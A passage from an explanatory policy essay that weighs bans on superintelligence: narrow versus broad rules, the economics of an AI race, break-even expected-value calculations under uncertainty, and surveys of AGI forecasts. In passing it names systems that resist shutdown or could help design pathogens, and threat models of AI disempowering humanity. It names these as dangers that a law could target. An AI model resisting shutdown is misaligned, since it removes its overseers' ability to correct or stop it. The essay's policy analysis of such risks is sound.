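Sanders and Casar's outcome ban goes further, because its second definition covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. Such a system might be bad at law and at writing novels but still be able to design a virus that killed billions of people. So even if superintelligence is impossible, a system covered by that definition could be possible and well worth forbidding. Even Kaplan accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, and he thinks there should be a clear international statement that doing so is unacceptable.

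Kaplan could reply that governments should ban the dangerous uses directly. A rule against helping people design pathogens would protect the public without stopping anyone from building a better translation program. If superintelligence is impossible, banning specific uses is usually the better approach. Legislators should then judge each part of a broader ban by whether it prevents more harm than a narrower rule would.

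However, a narrow rule isn't always enough. AI models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so a developer trying to build a better chemistry tutor may also make the model more useful to poisoners. If officials can't test reliably for the dangerous skill, or developers can't remove it, a limit on the whole model might be the only rule that works. That would be a good reason to restrict some advanced AI, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

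A ban might also end a wasteful race. Roll Call quotes Donald Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If superintelligence is impossible, nobody can win that race, but governments and companies can still spend heavily on trying. Suppose two rivals each spend an extra $200 billion a year only because each fears that the other will build superintelligence first. If the better chips and software that each develops are worth $120 billion a year to it, each loses $80 billion a year. Neither dares to stop alone, so both would benefit from an agreement to stop together.

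If the by-products were worth $250 billion instead, the race would be a good investment even though its goal was impossible, and a ban would make both rivals poorer. Much AI spending also has nothing to do with superintelligence, because customers will pay for today's models. If the fear is the only problem, correcting it would be cheaper than setting up inspections, though people who have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars may be hard to persuade.

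### Whether a ban would spread a myth

A law against something imaginary may also make people more likely to believe in it. James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer, calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" with little basis in scientific consensus, according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, which discusses a December 2025 essay in Noema. He points out that the people who warn about it most loudly are often the ones building the systems. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he describes technology leaders as "prophets" who say that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it.

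A critic who shares this view could argue that a ban would give these prophets the government's endorsement. If Congress threatened people with 20 years in prison for building superintelligence, voters and investors would reasonably conclude that somebody was close to building it. That could raise the share prices of the companies the law was meant to restrain. Kaplan thinks Anthropic already benefits from "free PR" when people describe its Mythos model as nearly superintelligent.

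The worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Most people who supported the chemtrail laws presumably already believed in chemtrails. Campaigners and company executives have also promoted the idea of superintelligence for years without a law, so a new one might not add much.

One of O'Sullivan's complaints supports a ban. He argues that when people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a few technologists get to decide the future. A ban challenges that attitude by treating the decision as one for voters and their representatives. Lawmakers worried about spreading a myth could write the law around specific dangers, such as systems that design weapons or resist shutdown, and leave out the word "superintelligence", as Kaplan wants.

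### Counting lost benefits consistently

Many opponents of a ban warn that it would deprive the public of medical cures and economic growth. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban can't deprive anyone of its benefits, so critics who make both claims contradict themselves. They can consistently say that a ban would deprive people of the benefits of lesser AI, but then they have to show that the law would restrict it.

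Kaplan passes this test. He says the current progress in Stanford's science departments is being made "not by superintelligence, but merely" by today's early AI systems. He also has a reason to expect a ban to affect such systems, since he thinks an effective ban would have to stop all related research. He may be too pessimistic about what lawmakers can draft, but his reasoning is consistent with his view that superintelligence doesn't exist.

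Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington that opposed Sanders and Casar's bill on the day they announced it. In ITIF's statement (2026), he writes that "more capable AI systems" could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He calls many of the most serious risks speculative but doesn't say that superintelligence is impossible, so he hasn't contradicted himself.

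Someone who did think superintelligence impossible could borrow most of Castro's argument, because "more capable" means only better than today's AI. The argument would work against the bill's pause on advanced AI, which could delay useful models whether or not superintelligence is possible. It would fail against a clearly worded outcome ban, because if superintelligence is impossible, companies could keep improving medical AI as far as they were able. Casar makes a similar distinction when he says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

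Castro doesn't always distinguish a ban on superintelligence from a ban on advanced AI. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) warns about the effects of "prohibiting advanced AI", including a halt to scientific progress. Its evidence is what today's AI systems are doing for medicine, materials science and climate research. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect those systems unless its definition was too broad.

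He also treats future benefits and future risks differently. He contrasts "tangible" benefits with speculative dangers, but the tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, while the benefits he says a ban would sacrifice are still in the future. Those are reasonable to expect, because better AI has been useful before. But it is just as reasonable to expect better AI to be more useful to hackers and weapons makers, so anyone who counts the future benefits should count these risks too.

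Castro argues that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped, and could gain a decisive lead. If superintelligence is impossible, China can't build it either, so a pure outcome ban would give China no lead in superintelligence. But if the United States alone stopped training better models, China could gain a lead in lesser AI, which might still matter a great deal to its military and economy.

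## How doubt about impossibility changes the case for a ban

Nobody can be completely sure that superintelligence is impossible. A critic might be 95% sure, but if the possible harm is large enough, whether a ban is worthwhile can depend on the remaining 5% chance that superintelligence is possible.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied safety reports that put the chance of a catastrophe close to zero. They point out that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

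P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

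If an argument concludes that something is impossible, a case Ord and colleagues mention, P(*X* | *A*) is zero and only the second term remains. Something can still have a real chance of happening despite a proof that it is impossible, because the proof may be wrong.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough by itself to support a number that low.

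Serious errors are fairly common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They sort errors into three kinds:

- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat.
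- Model: the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

The mathematical arguments against superintelligence are strongest in their calculations. The no-free-lunch theorems are correct, and a computer could check their proofs. The arguments are weakest in how they model real machines and real tasks. Guerzhoy, for example, objects that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues allows distributions of behaviour that no human population would produce. Checking the algebra again wouldn't reduce doubts about the model.

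A second argument that superintelligence is impossible can reduce the doubt left by the first. If each argument has a 5% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But several of the arguments against superintelligence assume that a machine has to reproduce human thought to outperform it, so they could easily fail together.

### Where a ban breaks even

Suppose the critic who is 95% confident also thinks that, if the argument fails, there is a 40% chance that superintelligence is possible. The other 60% allows for obstacles that the argument didn't mention. The chance that superintelligence is possible is then

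0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%.

Let *C* be the loss a ban causes whether or not superintelligence is possible, and let *H* be the harm the ban would avert if it is possible. If the probability that superintelligence is possible is 0.02, the ban breaks even when 0.02 × *H* = *C*, so *H* has to be 50 times *C*.

| Confidence in the argument | Chance that superintelligence is possible if the argument fails | Overall chance | Harm averted must be at least |
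|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 40% | 0.04% | 2,500 times the cost |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% | 250 times |
| 95% | 10% | 0.5% | 200 times |
| 95% | 40% | 2% | 50 times |
| 95% | 80% | 4% | 25 times |
| 80% | 40% | 8% | 12.5 times |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 5 times |

A small rise in confidence that superintelligence is impossible, from 95% to 99%, cuts the doubt to a fifth and so makes a ban five times harder to justify. Critics therefore need to say whether "impossible" means 95% or 99.9% confidence, but few do.

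*H* is smaller than the catastrophe that campaigners fear, because superintelligence could be possible without anyone building it or without doing any harm. To use some invented numbers, suppose that if superintelligence is possible, there is a 50% chance that somebody would build it without a ban, a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that a ban would prevent this. The chance that the ban prevents a catastrophe is

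0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If a ban has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to be 2,000 times as bad as the ban's own harms to justify it. Most disasters probably wouldn't be that bad, but human extinction might be, because a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving eight billion people amounts to four million lives saved on average.

The benefits of superintelligence should also be subtracted from *H*. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, a ban would prevent those cures. Like the harm, they depend on superintelligence being possible, so the same 2% applies to both. Someone who expects superintelligence to do more good than harm has no reason to ban it, however likely it is to be possible. The probability matters when comparing *H* with *C*. *C* is small for a clearly worded law against the finished system and much larger for limits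 on chips and research.

The calculation applies to people who think superintelligence is impossible, in principle or in practice. A critic who denies only the intelligence explosion has given no reason to put the chance of superintelligence as low as 2%. The calculation is harder to apply to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, because a meaningless statement has no probability, but a critic who makes that claim can still allow a 5% chance that it is wrong.

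### Small chances of enormous harm

One objection is that multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its size can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth taking. Similarly, if a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe isn't enough to justify a ban, a campaigner can imagine a catastrophe a thousand times worse.

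Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in which their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so would destroy the world. They answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

Superintelligence differs from the pencil because people can describe how it might cause a disaster, and companies are trying to build it. But a ban could cause disasters too, and anyone who counts small risks from superintelligence has to count small risks from a ban as well. If enforcing a treaty carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war, that risk might well outweigh a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing something worse.

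*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers someone who dismisses a 2% chance well. Governments already spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although experts put the annual chance of a large one at about one in a billion. The reply is less helpful once several more uncertain steps have reduced the 2% to 1 in 2,000.

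The inputs are also uncertain. Nobody has measured the 40%, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give the similar term in their collider example. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that imprecise, contested probabilities are unavoidable in risk management, because doing nothing is also a choice. The calculation is most useful for finding which number a disagreement depends on. It is much less trustworthy when the answer depends on whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion, since nobody can tell those apart by judgment.

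Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If a critic thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper's method is mistaken, and that the impossibility argument should be taken at face value if it is, the 2% falls to 0.2%. The ban would then have to avert harm worth 500 times its cost.

### What AI experts expect

Surveys suggest that few experts are close to 95% sure that machines will never outperform people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts later surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and used the same phrase for AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

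Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer answers from a standing panel that includes "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. To count as AGI in this survey, a system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. This standard is well above an average worker's ability but below superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the average forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

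The boldest recent forecasts come from much smaller groups. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports the forecast that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave on 25 November.

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Answer |
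|---|---|---|---|
| 170 experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by about 2040–2050 |
| 738 AI researchers | 2022 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2060 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 |
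| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 50% by 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

The institute's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, and the other 20% covers everything that could prevent it, including wars, bans and high costs as well as impossibility. Superintelligence is a further step beyond AGI. *2022 ai expert survey results* reports that the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Multiplying 80% by 60% gives 48%, which would lower the break-even harm to about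 twice the cost of a ban. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different people answering different questions, but it is far above 2%.

Small changes in a survey's wording can move forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The median date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although occupations consist of tasks. The wording can also leave sceptics out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part. One problem was that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people, which not every researcher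 accepts.

AI experts aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. It also describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. Alpöge and Claude proved one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In April and May 2026, the institute's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours at that success rate.

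Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. This is a reason to move the broad surveys' dates earlier, though 18 months of data can't show how long the trend will last.

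The AI Futures Project's forecast needs caution for a different reason. Lifland and colleagues changed it substantially, mainly because of one report, METR's on Anthropic, so it could move back. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as they now infer. They also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

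Researchers' doubts are often about particular methods. In the AAAI's 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun likewise said in a May 2025 interview, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) won't lead to human-level AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence, and he is working on one. If he is right, superintelligence may take longer, and a compute limit designed around language models may not cover the method that works.

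Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it has become hard to find tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon. But the 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen.

### Jet engines in 1920

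In June 2026, LeCun responded to Miotti's proposal by comparing a treaty on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. In February, he had suggested that superintelligence might not arrive in his lifetime (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

LeCun's jet engine analogy supports the claim that superintelligence isn't possible yet better than the claim that it never will be, because jet engines turned out to work. The French engineer Maxime Guillaume applied for a patent on one in 1921, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939. Someone who accepts the analogy should expect superintelligence eventually, and so has a reason to wait before regulating it but no reason to be indifferent to it.

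Waiting has advantages. Lawmakers in 1920 would have known almost nothing about how jets would work or what dangers they would pose, and a ban might have delayed a technology that later carried billions of passengers. Aviation authorities could write good safety rules because they learned from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Campaigners for a ban think the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to write new rules. The comparison with jets doesn't address this concern because it applies only to technologies whose failures people can survive.

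Restrictions can also be easier to adopt before a technology exists, because no company or army depends on it yet. In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But early restrictions can lapse. In 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 aircraft looked more useful in war, and Germany and France were among the powers that refused to renew the agreement.

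The philosopher David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they do, changing it is slow and expensive. LeCun emphasises how little people know at the early stage. Miotti emphasises the expense of changing course later, and argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

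Whether waiting is safe depends on how much warning people would get and how long a ban takes to set up. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and it came into force four years after governments began signing it in 1993. Governments could wait several years and still have time for a process like that if superintelligence is coming around 2050, but they are already too late if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

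Governments can prepare for a ban without imposing one. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly urges policymakers to find out now how far companies have automated their research. Preparing in this way costs far less than stopping development, so by the break-even calculation, a much smaller chance of superintelligence would justify it. It would also let governments impose a ban sooner if they later decided they needed one.
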